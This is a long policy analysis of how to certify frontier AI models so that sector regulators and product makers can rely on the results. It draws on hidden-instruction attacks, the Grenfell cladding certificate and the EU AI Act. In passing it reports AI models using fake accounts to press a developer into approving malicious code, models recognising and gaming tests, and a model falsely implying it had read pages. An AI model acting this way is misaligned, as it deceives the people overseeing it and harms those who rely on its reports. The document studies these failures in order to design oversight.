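Automation makes the middle rows affordable. If each trial cost ten cents (an invented price), 300,000 trials would cost $30,000 and 30 million would cost $3 million, but 3 billion would cost $300 million. Which row is good enough depends on the harm. It may be tolerable for ten patients a day across a country's hospitals to get a slightly worse summary, but because even one person getting working instructions for a pathogen is intolerable, the regulator needs the bottom row or something beyond it for harms of that kind.

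Engineers of aircraft software have faced the same problem. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered targets such as one failure in a billion hours of operation. Running one copy of a program for a billion hours takes more than 114,000 years, and running a thousand copies side by side still takes over a century. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not establish reliability at that level.

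Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. If engineers start with no other evidence and a program runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is roughly *t*/(*t* + *s*). A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has about a 92% chance of lasting another month without a failure, but only about a 9% chance of lasting another decade. They found that other evidence, such as good development practice or the record of similar programs, raised the level of reliability that engineers could defend, but not to one failure in a billion hours.

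### What a safety case adds

For rare catastrophes, then, the regulator has to rely partly on argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Certified Safe* suggests writing it in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of tree diagram that engineers use for submarines and railways. The main claim is at the top and splits into smaller claims until an experiment or a document can support each one.

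If testers check each safeguard separately, no single test has to establish the whole safety claim. Suppose a request for a nerve agent has to get past the model's own refusal, a separate filter and a monitor that watches accounts. If each lets through one request in 1,000, and they fail independently, all three will fail together on one request in a billion. Testers can check each safeguard with 3,000 trials.

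This calculation depends almost entirely on the three safeguards failing independently. A request written in an obscure code might get past all three at once, particularly if all three are language models with similar training. If one request in 10,000 does so, the joint failure rate is at least one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the rate obtained by multiplying their separate failure rates. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to running several separately written programs together, since nobody could show by experiment that the programs failed independently at such low rates. A safety case can't remove the assumption, but it makes the developer state it so that a reviewer can challenge it.

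### Why tests of AI models prove less than the formula suggests

The formula 3/*n* assumes independent trials too, and ordinary test sets don't provide them. A tester who needs 3,000 letters will probably write a hundred and have a model reword each one until there are thirty versions. A model that resists one version will probably resist the other twenty-nine. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size,

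*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of versions per letter and *ρ* runs from 0, if the versions have nothing to do with each other, to 1, if they always succeed or fail together. At *ρ* = 0.5 the 3,000 letters are worth about 194. The bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to roughly 1.5%, and the requirement of one in 1,000 is nowhere near proved.

Real letters also differ from test letters, because attackers keep whatever works. And testers can be wrong about the conditions of their own test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into real companies' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

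Working out what had happened was also a sampling problem. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a batch that included the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. A certificate that reports no failures should include some account of how thorough the search was.

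A model may also behave well because it has detected the test. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether this is because their training improved or because they realised they were being tested. A regulator would want to certify the newer models in the first case and refuse in the second, but the test results look the same in both.

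Suppose, for illustration, that a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 of the 3,000 trials then provide evidence about real use, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognises every test, a clean run of any length provides no evidence about real use. Testers can make recognition harder, for instance by replaying real hospital letters with the names removed, but they can't work out from the scores what share of tests the model recognised.

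*Certified Safe* cites the case of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. The deception ended when an employee ignored his supervisors' instructions and told regulators. Volkswagen staff installed the software deliberately, but a model could learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, and then no employee would know about it to alert regulators.

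### An outside review of a developer's own case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) works much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend, rests on eight claims. The first is that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. Others are that known misalignment would do little harm, that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage, though the report rates mitigation of the severe, unnoticed kind as only "somewhat likely". One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

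METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe a fairly light review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and did not investigate inside the company. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review or redacted it, but did neither.

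The reviewers' best guess was that, as Anthropic had concluded, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A banking regulator who read only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring.

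An agreement on these grounds supports only a short-lived guarantee. Once models are more capable, the argument will have to rely on training and safeguards, the parts that persuaded METR least. There are already signs of this shift. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. Its best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. The post adds that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter for chemical and biological requests.

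METR has since had much better access. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and that it would have no veto over their published risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

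In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR's better access therefore did not give everyone else better evidence. METR was free to disclose the redactions and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, but readers still have to take its judgement on trust. A medical regulator would have to do the same with any certificate that rests on confidential material. There is some reason to think that METR doesn't automatically accept Anthropic's conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it then wrote an updated review in expectation of changes to the report.

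### Is approval the right model?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell doubt that approval regulation, at least in a simple form, suits frontier AI. Carpenter is a political scientist who wrote a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They argue that the product is hard to define because a model changes with fine-tuning and with the tools around it, whereas a drug is a fixed substance at a fixed dose. They also argue that nobody can give meaningful probabilities for some harms, that risks can spread from one user to others, and that responsibility is divided among the many companies between the developer and the public.

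*Certified Safe*, which cites Carpenter and Ezell, concedes much of this by rating the list of requirements and the demonstrations as deep problems. It replies that approval makes developers pay for better tests, because they need those tests to sell, and that a regulator can start with broad principles and tighten them as it learns. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval permanently, because they expect that better evaluation methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could remove some of the obstacles.

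Cotra (2026), who works with METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature when companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to work more like ordinary scientists, who come up with hypotheses, look for evidence in many ways, and publish as much of it as they can.

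These objections are much weaker against a certificate that lists separate guarantees than against a single verdict that a model is safe. The guarantee about hidden instructions specifies a configuration, a type of failure and a rate, so testers can check it by counting failures. Nobody can yet write a comparable guarantee about loss of control, so a certificate should report the evidence on that risk without guaranteeing anything.

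### Who should make the finding

*Certified Safe* gives the job of testing models to an imaginary Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. A public agency can have legal powers to inspect and has no customers to please, but it would struggle to hire. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress allows civil servants to be paid. He also points out that the president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, so an American agency's findings could shift with the party in power.

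This is why an industry-funded body under federal supervision has attracted interest. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls such a body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, and it could pay market salaries and employ people with security clearances.

The FARO's weakness is that the first audits would cover developers' procedures rather than their models. Until technical standards exist, outside auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework. They would work from predefined sets of documents, the developer could fix problems before the auditors finalised their report, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. Before releasing a new model, the developer would attest that it had followed its framework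 and done appropriate tests. A medical regulator couldn't learn from any of this how a model behaves, and wouldn't see the audit report anyway. Google expects audits of the models themselves later, though.

Thomas's version would be more useful to a relying party, because models would have to pass a set of safety tests, and one group of staff would design the tests while another ran them. He would give independent governors a two- or three-seat majority on the board, like FINRA's 12 to 10. New independent governors would need the support of both the industry members and the sitting independent ones. Demis Hassabis has imagined Turing Award winners in these seats. Thomas would prefer people with the temperament of an activist investor, which seems right because much of the job is refusing what rich companies want.

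The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), are a third option. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says that only developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to retain one. The IVO could see unredacted material at any time, far more access than Google's auditors would get. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

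The IVO has to judge something vaguer, which is whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest assessors could disagree about that, and the developer appears to choose its own IVO, so it has an incentive to pick the more lenient one. The bill bans material misrepresentation in reports and requires a yearly study of whether IVOs remain independent of the industry. Companies that would be assessed are also helping to write the rules for assessors. Anthropic has sent Congress its own draft, which leaked, and which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others.

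Independence is hard to achieve even when an evaluator takes no fees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties like these might have to step aside. Such ties are hard to avoid because few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and most of those people know each other. The lack of authority is easier to fix, because a statute could give an evaluator access that the developer cannot end.

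A developer can also profit from choice when every evaluator is honest. Take a model that obeys hidden instructions exactly once in 1,000 times, and so just misses the requirement. An evaluator who runs 3,000 fresh trials will still see no failures about 5% of the time. If the developer hires five evaluators and shows the regulator only the best result, the chance of a clean one is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%,

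and with ten evaluators it is 40%. Nobody has misreported anything.

Cotra's remedy is to publish evaluators' methods and evidence, so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are lenient. It also helps if one evaluator applies the same methods to several companies, as METR did with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But those companies took part by choice, and outsiders can only check results that are published. The top-level regulator could address this by assigning the evaluator itself and requiring every test to be registered before it begins, so that the four evaluations that found failures are on file alongside the one that found none.

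## Writing a certificate that others can build on

The triage company will probably never see the test records, only the certificate, which may be a few pages long. It will have to work out from the certificate whether a result from someone else's laboratory applies to its own product. Engineers who build systems from other companies' parts have a theory for this problem, called contract-based design.

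### A promise with a condition attached

An assume-guarantee contract pairs a promise about a component with an assumption about its surroundings, and the promise applies only where the assumption is true. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) developed an early mathematical model of these contracts, and Benveniste, Damm and colleagues (2018) developed a general theory in *Contracts for System Design*. According to *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014), the aim is to let a company hand the design of parts to its suppliers and still be sure that the parts will work together.

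Call every sequence of inputs and outputs that could conceivably occur a behaviour. Let *A* be the behaviours in which the surroundings are as assumed, *G* those in which the promise holds, *K* those the component can produce, and *E* those its actual surroundings allow. The component meets its contract if

*K* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*,

meaning that the promise holds whenever the assumption does. The finished product can only behave in ways that both the component and its surroundings allow, which is *K* ∩ *E*. So

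if *K* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G* and *E* ⊆ *A*, then *K* ∩ *E* ⊆ *G*.

Suppose the model ignores hidden instructions whenever the product labels outside documents as documents. If the triage assistant always labels them, it ignores hidden instructions too. The top-level regulator can establish that the model behaves this way, but only the triage company can establish that the assistant always labels documents, because the regulator has never seen the assistant. The contract doesn't apply when the labelling assumption fails, so a model that obeyed every instruction in an unlabelled letter would still meet it.

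*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the standard test for whether one contract (*A*₂, *G*₂) can replace another (*A*₁, *G*₁). The replacement must cover at least the same circumstances (*A*₂ ⊇ *A*₁) and guarantee at least as much (*G*₂ ⊆ *G*₁). If the medical regulator wants fewer than 1 failure in 500 on letters of up to ten pages, a certificate for fewer than 1 in 1,000 on letters of up to twenty pages is enough. A certificate for 1 in 10,000 on English letters is not enough for a hospital that also receives letters in Polish, because it doesn't cover the Polish letters at any failure rate.

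Contracts can also be circular. Say the frontier developer guarantees that the model ignores hidden instructions as long as the product screens out suspicious letters first. The triage company uses the same model for screening, and guarantees that the screening works as long as the model ignores hidden instructions. Each company assumes what the other promises. Together, the contracts establish only that both promises hold or both fail, so a letter that fools the model during both screening and triage breaks neither contract. A reviewer should check for this whenever a product uses a model to screen its own inputs.

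The rule above deals in certainties, whereas a certificate for an AI model will usually give a rate. Let *p* be the certified failure rate when the assumption holds, and *q* the share of cases in which it doesn't. The product's failure rate is then at most

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*.

If the certified rate *p* is 0.1% and the labelling step misses 1% of letters, the limit is about 1.1%, eleven times the certified rate. Nearly all of that comes from the labelling, so a medical regulator with a week to work on hidden instructions should spend most of it on the labelling step.

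### Car parts designed for no particular car

The flat electric motor that might drive any wheel is a "safety element out of context" under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard. A more typical example is a microcontroller, a small computer on a chip, which might be used in the steering of one car and the brakes of another.

The supplier has to guess what safety requirements a car maker will place on the chip, including a level of rigour from A to D, with D the strictest. It writes down these requirements and its assumptions about the design around the chip, then develops the chip to meet the requirements. The car maker gets a safety manual that lists the assumptions. Such manuals commonly call for a supply voltage monitor and an external watchdog, a separate circuit that steps in if the chip stops responding.

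The car maker then compares every assumption with the real vehicle. Suppose the supplier assumed that the steering could tolerate a fault for ten milliseconds, and built the chip to catch faults within eight. If the actual steering becomes dangerous after five, the guarantee is useless in that car, even though the chip works as designed. The car maker must then redesign the steering, ask for a different chip, or show by analysis that the mismatch does no harm.

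Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, doubt that all of this carries over. Car engineers can systematically describe the conditions a driving system will meet, but Mock and colleagues think this is practically impossible for the inputs of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others adapt. They want one check of the model and another of whether the product built on it does its job. They also report that companies still struggle with a far simpler component, a text-recognition tool that they cannot look inside. The triage assistant also needs such a tool to read scanned letters.

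A certificate needs to describe the inputs for which one particular guarantee holds, and "typed English letters of up to twenty pages" is a manageable description. It doesn't need to list everything a frontier model might receive, which nobody can do.

### Smart cards that reuse a chip's certificate

The closest working precedent is in bank cards and electronic passports, where one company makes the chip and another writes the software that runs on it. Testing the chip is slow and expensive because the laboratory attacks it with lasers and tries to extract secret data from small changes in its power consumption. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, a card maker can reuse the chip's certificate through a procedure called composite evaluation.

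The laboratory that evaluates the chip writes a report for the certification body, which issues the certificate and publishes a summary. The laboratory also writes a confidential report for whoever will evaluate cards built on the chip, covering the attacks it tried and what the software must do for the chip's defences to work. For example, the software might have to run a sensitive calculation twice and compare the answers, in case a laser has corrupted one of them.

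The chip's certificate saves the card's evaluator a large part of the work, because the evaluator doesn't have to repeat the tests on the chip. The evaluator still confirms that the card contains the certified version of the chip, that the claims for the card are consistent with those for the chip, and that the software follows the chip maker's instructions. The evaluator then attacks the complete card, because the software and chip together may have a weakness that neither has alone.

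The way card makers handle assumptions about the chip's surroundings is worth copying. The card maker must sort them all into three groups: those irrelevant to this card, those the card's own design takes care of, and those left over, which become conditions on the bank or passport office that issues the card. This keeps any assumption from being overlooked. The confidential report is normally valid for eighteen months, after which the chip needs to be reassessed against newer attacks.

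A frontier model is harder to certify than a chip, because a chip doesn't change after it leaves the factory and does a limited number of things. But the paperwork for chips would transfer quite well to models.

### What went wrong at Grenfell Tower

On June 14, 2017, a fire spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. It spread so fast mainly because of the cladding, which was made of panels with polyethylene between two thin sheets of aluminium. The panels had a certificate, and *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), a volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, reconstructs how that certificate came to be written.

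Arconic, the manufacturer, sold the panels as flat sheets, which specialist firms either riveted to a frame or folded into trays, called cassettes, and hung on rails. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both forms. The riveted form appeared to earn class B on the European scale for reaction to fire, although an Arconic manager later wrote that the company had got this result by "arranging" the system to pass. The laboratory had to stop the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was giving off too much heat.

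Arconic then applied to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products. Its contract required it to hand over the test data it had, but it sent the riveted result, withheld the cassette result, and persuaded the BBA to certify the panel in general rather than for a particular way of fixing it. The French report stated that the class applied only to the riveted form. The British certificate omitted that restriction and showed both forms without distinguishing between them.

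According to the certificate, issued in January 2008, the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". Class 0 was a British rating that official guidance accepted for the outside of tall buildings. The British tests behind this statement had used a different, fire-retardant version of the panel. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry also found that the same phrase had several meanings in other BBA certificates. In some cases the panel had passed the British tests, in others the same panel in another colour had passed them, and in others the panel had only a European class B. Readers could not tell from the phrase which was meant.

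The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) traces the certificate through the refurbishment. On April 23, 2014, Arconic's saleswoman sent it to Harley, the cladding contractor. Harley forwarded it to Rydon, the main contractor, and Rydon sent it to the architects, Studio E, the same day. Nobody at the three firms examined it with any care. The lead architect had never read the section on fire. At Harley, Ray Bailey had read the certificate in 2008 for an earlier project, but only to check that it confirmed Class 0. The council's building control officer, whose core duties included scrutinising such certificates, did not look beyond the first page. Rydon's manager assumed the panels were suitable because his firm and Harley had put similar ones on earlier towers, although those panels were riveted and the ones used on Grenfell Tower were cassettes.

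A careful reader would have found some of the problems. The certificate warned that other colours might perform differently, and the BBA considered that it covered three finishes, none of them the silver used on the tower. The certificate also mentioned the fire-retardant version, which none of Rydon's witnesses had known about. But even a careful reader could not have learned from it that the cassettes had failed, because Arconic had kept that from the certifier. Considered as a contract, the certificate made an ambiguous promise and left out the assumption that mattered most, riveted fixing.

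Arconic argued that the certificate only recorded how the panels could perform in a suitable configuration. The Inquiry rejected this because builders treat a certificate as a complete account of a product's performance, including how it varies between uses. AI developers will also be tempted to have a model certified on its performance in a favourable configuration, since they can usually find some combination of filters and instructions that scores well.

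The certificate became less reliable over time. The European classification reports expired after five years, but the BBA's reviewers thought that a panel's rating could not change unless the panel did, and saw no need to look for new fire tests. By the end of January 2014, both forms of the panel had dropped to class E. Arconic told its sales staff within days but did not tell the BBA. Three days after the fire, a BBA email to board members said it would have helped if the certificate had included the words "not to be used above 18m", according to The Independent's *Grenfell cladding had ‘vintage safety certificate’ at time of deadly fire*.

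### What a model certificate has to contain

A certificate for people further down the chain needs to contain rather more than the deployment card in *Certified Safe*:

- The exact version and configuration, including filters and settings. "Reynobond" covered panels that burned very differently, and the name of a model family is just as loose.
- Each guarantee as a limit or rate that somebody could prove wrong, with the number and kind of tests behind it and the level of confidence. Phrases like "may be regarded as" should have one published meaning or stay out.
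- The conditions of use for each guarantee, next to that guarantee. One general list at the back would leave the reader to guess which condition protects which promise.
- Exclusions in plain words, on the first page. They matter most for uses that a reader would naturally assume the certificate covers.
- An expiry date for each guarantee, no later than the date when its evidence goes out of date.
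- A note of which parts are public, which are confidential, and who may see the confidential parts.

Here is an invented certificate for an invented model, the one behind the triage assistant. The right-hand column is not part of the certificate.

| Item | Wording of the certificate | Use to the triage company |
|---|---|---|
| Not covered | Medical accuracy; handwriting and images; languages other than English; several agents sharing notes | None. It must deal with these itself |
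| Model and configuration | Larch 5, build 5.1.88, on the developer's own service, with input filter 12 on and no fine-tuning | Yes. It requests this build by number and has not fine-tuned it |
| Fixed version | The developer will serve this build unchanged until the certificate expires | Yes. This rules out an unannounced change overnight |
| Hidden instructions | The model obeys an instruction hidden in an outside document in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases (95% confidence; one failure in 5,000 separately written documents). Conditions: the product labels the document as a document; typed English text; up to 20 pages | Partly. Some letters contain handwriting or are in other languages |
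| Unrequested actions | The model opens or changes something that nobody asked it to in fewer than 1 in 500 tasks (95% confidence; none in 1,500 tasks). Conditions: one agent working alone; at most five tools | Yes, until it adds a second agent |
| Honest account of reading | No guarantee. In 6% of tests on files of over 50 pages, the model implied that it had read pages it had not | No. It can log which pages the model opens and show the doctor |
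| Chemical weapons | With filter 12 on, expert testers got no significant help in 400 hours of attempts | It applies, but has no bearing on triage |
| Expiry | August 31, 2027, for all guarantees | It must plan its next review before then |
| Confidential annex | Test documents and methods of attack, open to sectoral regulators | It can't read this, but the medical regulator can |

The single failure on hidden instructions doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but supporting it now takes more trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures and about 4.7/*n* after *n* trials with one, so ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes around 4,750 trials instead of 3,000.

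That guarantee also requires the most work from the company. Suppose that of every 100 referral letters, 90 are typed in English and 10 contain handwriting or are in another language. If the assistant reads them all, the assumption fails for a tenth of them and the limit on the failure rate rises to about 10%, which is too high to be useful. The company could test the model on these other letters itself or ask the frontier developer to have the certificate extended. It could also send them to a nurse without letting the model read them, which makes the assumption true by design and is probably the easiest option.

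The last option depends on the text-recognition tool noticing which letters are awkward. If it misses one in twenty of them, 0.5% of all letters slip past, and the limit comes to roughly 0.65%. The medical regulator can then drop its own test of the model on typed letters, but should test the sorting step thoroughly. Even 0.65% may be optimistic, because it assumes that hidden instructions are no more common in awkward letters than in others. An attacker could read the public certificate, see that it excludes handwriting, and write the hidden instruction by hand.

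### Detail and secrecy

The top-level regulator has good reason to leave some details out of a certificate. A full account of the testing would include the attacks that came closest to working, which future attackers could use as instructions. It might also reveal how a developer's filters work, and developers who expect their trade secrets to be published will tell the regulator as little as they can.

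Vague conditions are an easy way to avoid this, but they make the certificate useless. "Use with appropriate safeguards" gives no information and commits nobody to anything. A reasonable standard for a condition is that two competent reviewers, assessing the same product separately, would agree on whether it complies. "The product labels outside documents as documents" meets that standard, but "The product handles outside documents responsibly" does not.

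The smart-card industry handles this by separating conditions from evidence. Anyone who has to meet a condition must be able to read it, but only evaluators receive the attack details. Medical regulators already use something similar, called master files, which a supplier submits in confidence and a product maker can cite. With a confidential annex, the medical regulator could check the evidence itself, unlike the readers of METR's redacted assessment. The triage company would then be trusting two public bodies instead of one.

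In 2010 an Arconic manager told colleagues that the failure of the company's cassette panels to reach fire class B had to stay "VERY CONFIDENTIAL", according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry. The failure was neither a trade secret nor information that could help an attacker, and designers needed to know about it to judge the conditions under which they could use the panels safely. Arconic told the Inquiry that designers were responsible for choosing suitable materials. The Inquiry agreed only up to a point, because designers can't exercise that responsibility without the information.

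Sometimes a condition reveals a weakness. Suppose testers find that the model follows hidden instructions written in one obscure text encoding. If the condition named that encoding, attackers would know which one to use. The regulator can instead write a broader condition, such as "plain typed text only", which rules out the dangerous encoding along with many harmless ones. This is valid under the logic of contracts, because a guarantee that holds for every behaviour in *A* also holds for any smaller set inside *A*. However, some safe products would no longer qualify, so fewer checks could be reused. If even the broader condition would reveal too much, or if no ordinary product could meet it, the regulator should move the property to the list of exclusions.

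## Giving the certificate legal effect for those further down

The invented certificate for Larch 5, the model behind the triage assistant, does not oblige the medical-device regulator to do anything, so the regulator could still demand every test. Whether it may or must drop a test depends on the law it works under. Leaving aside protection from lawsuits, legislators can give a certificate one of four main strengths of legal effect.

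| Legal effect | What the sectoral regulator does with a guarantee | What it needs before it can demand a fresh test | Working example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Gives it whatever weight it likes | Nothing | Model documentation under the EU AI Act |
| Lighter procedure | Puts the product through a shorter review | A product that doesn't qualify for the shorter review | Registration of AI applications in China |
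| Rebuttable presumption | Accepts it by default | A specific reason | Cloud services for US federal agencies |
| Closed issue | Accepts it | Usually a change to the certificate itself | Certified nuclear reactor designs in the US |

Each step down the table makes it harder for a sectoral regulator to disagree with the certificate, which saves more work when the certificate is right but does more damage when it is wrong.

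### Information only: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives companies further down the chain a right to information. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose AI model (a wider category than frontier models) must write documentation for companies that intend to build on the model, and keep it up to date. The documentation should give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and allow them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the format and maximum size of its inputs, and the kind of data it was trained on. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but both provisions are still in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law with the changes marked.

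That list includes no test results. Developers of the most powerful models must document their evaluations, but they are required to share those documents only with national authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models. The triage company would learn from the minimum documentation how long a referral letter the model can take in, but not how often the model follows an instruction hidden in one. The general duty to explain limitations may entitle the company to more, though developers can protect their trade secrets.

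Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, points out that a company in this position depends heavily on the quality and completeness of what the developer writes. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that a developer can meet its obligations while disclosing little. She is mainly worried about regulators, but the triage company has less power to press for answers than they do. It may get no documentation at all for an open-source model, because Article 53 exempts those unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale danger. (A company that modifies a model heavily enough may take on a developer's duties itself.)

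National authorities have a separate route to information. Article 75(3) lets an authority that polices AI products ask the AI Office for help when it can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it can't get information about the underlying model. The Office must supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days. The 2026 amendments did not change this.

An authority can use Article 75(3) only if it is already investigating and has made every appropriate effort to get the information itself. The article doesn't extend to notified bodies, the private assessors that review most medical devices in Europe before sale. So the triage assistant's reviewer could not use it, but an authority investigating the assistant after something had gone wrong could.

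It will also get little use for a while, because national authorities have few high-risk requirements to enforce yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made the amendments, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Emergency triage arguably belongs in both groups.

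The amendments also gave the AI Office sole charge of many AI systems whose maker also made the underlying model, but not of medical devices and other regulated products. If Larch 5's developer launched its own triage assistant, a national authority would still be responsible for it. This division makes sense for a chain of certificates because it keeps clinical questions with people who know medicine.

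The Act has gained most in enforcement. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes a dedicated channel for companies that build on models to report the developers. So a triage company that receives useless documentation can now complain to an office with enforcement powers. The office can also evaluate the model itself, which would provide evidence for a certificate, but the Act doesn't turn the result into a finding that a product reviewer may rely on.

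Other parts of the Act already provide stronger legal effects. A company that tests its system in a regulatory sandbox (a trial under official supervision) can get an exit report, which assessors must count in its favour to speed up their review. A system with a recognised cybersecurity certificate is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the certificate covers them. Some systems that satisfy a separate EU law on cyber resilience are "deemed to comply" with those requirements outright.

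Europe could therefore give model certificates more force by borrowing a sentence from its own law. It might read: "A high-risk AI system built on a certified model shall be presumed to meet the requirements of Article 15 in so far as the certificate covers them and the system satisfies the conditions of use." (Article 15 deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.)

At present, not even the developers have such a presumption. Many of them demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, but the amendments state that these codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". This contradicts Martino Lena, who describes signing as creating a presumption of compliance. A harmonised European standard would grant one, but only for the developer's own duties, so it would not extend to the triage company.

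### A lighter procedure: filing and registration in China

China requires companies to file generative AI services with the national internet regulator if the services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. An application that directly calls an already filed model only has to register with the regulator's local office. The latest totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated November 20. The earlier ones come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

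| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies now complete more registrations, the lighter route, than filings. In 2025 they completed 330 registrations and 446 filings. In the first ten months of 2026 they completed 520 registrations and 497 filings, including 224 registrations and 133 filings in September and October alone.

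Filing a model takes a lot of work. Technical requirements published in 2024 by China's cybersecurity standards committee called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones. Registration spares application developers most of this work when they use a model that has already been through it.

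Other countries could usefully copy the arrangement's requirement that applications in service display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on the product's details page. A hospital could then look up which model its triage assistant runs on. But the number probably doesn't identify an exact version. Only one of the more than 1,100 existing filings changed in September and October, and it is hard to believe that only one company updated its model.

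China's example also falls short of what a medical regulator needs. The internet regulator handles both levels, so it relies on its own earlier work, and much of that work concerns content the government wants to suppress. A filing does not settle any question for the authorities that approve medical devices.

### A rebuttable presumption: cloud services for US agencies

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the closest model for a certificate that one public body issues and others rely on. The US government set it up in 2011 so that dozens of agencies would not each have to examine the same cloud service. An assessor tests the service against a standard list of security controls (323 for services of moderate sensitivity), and agencies can reuse the results.

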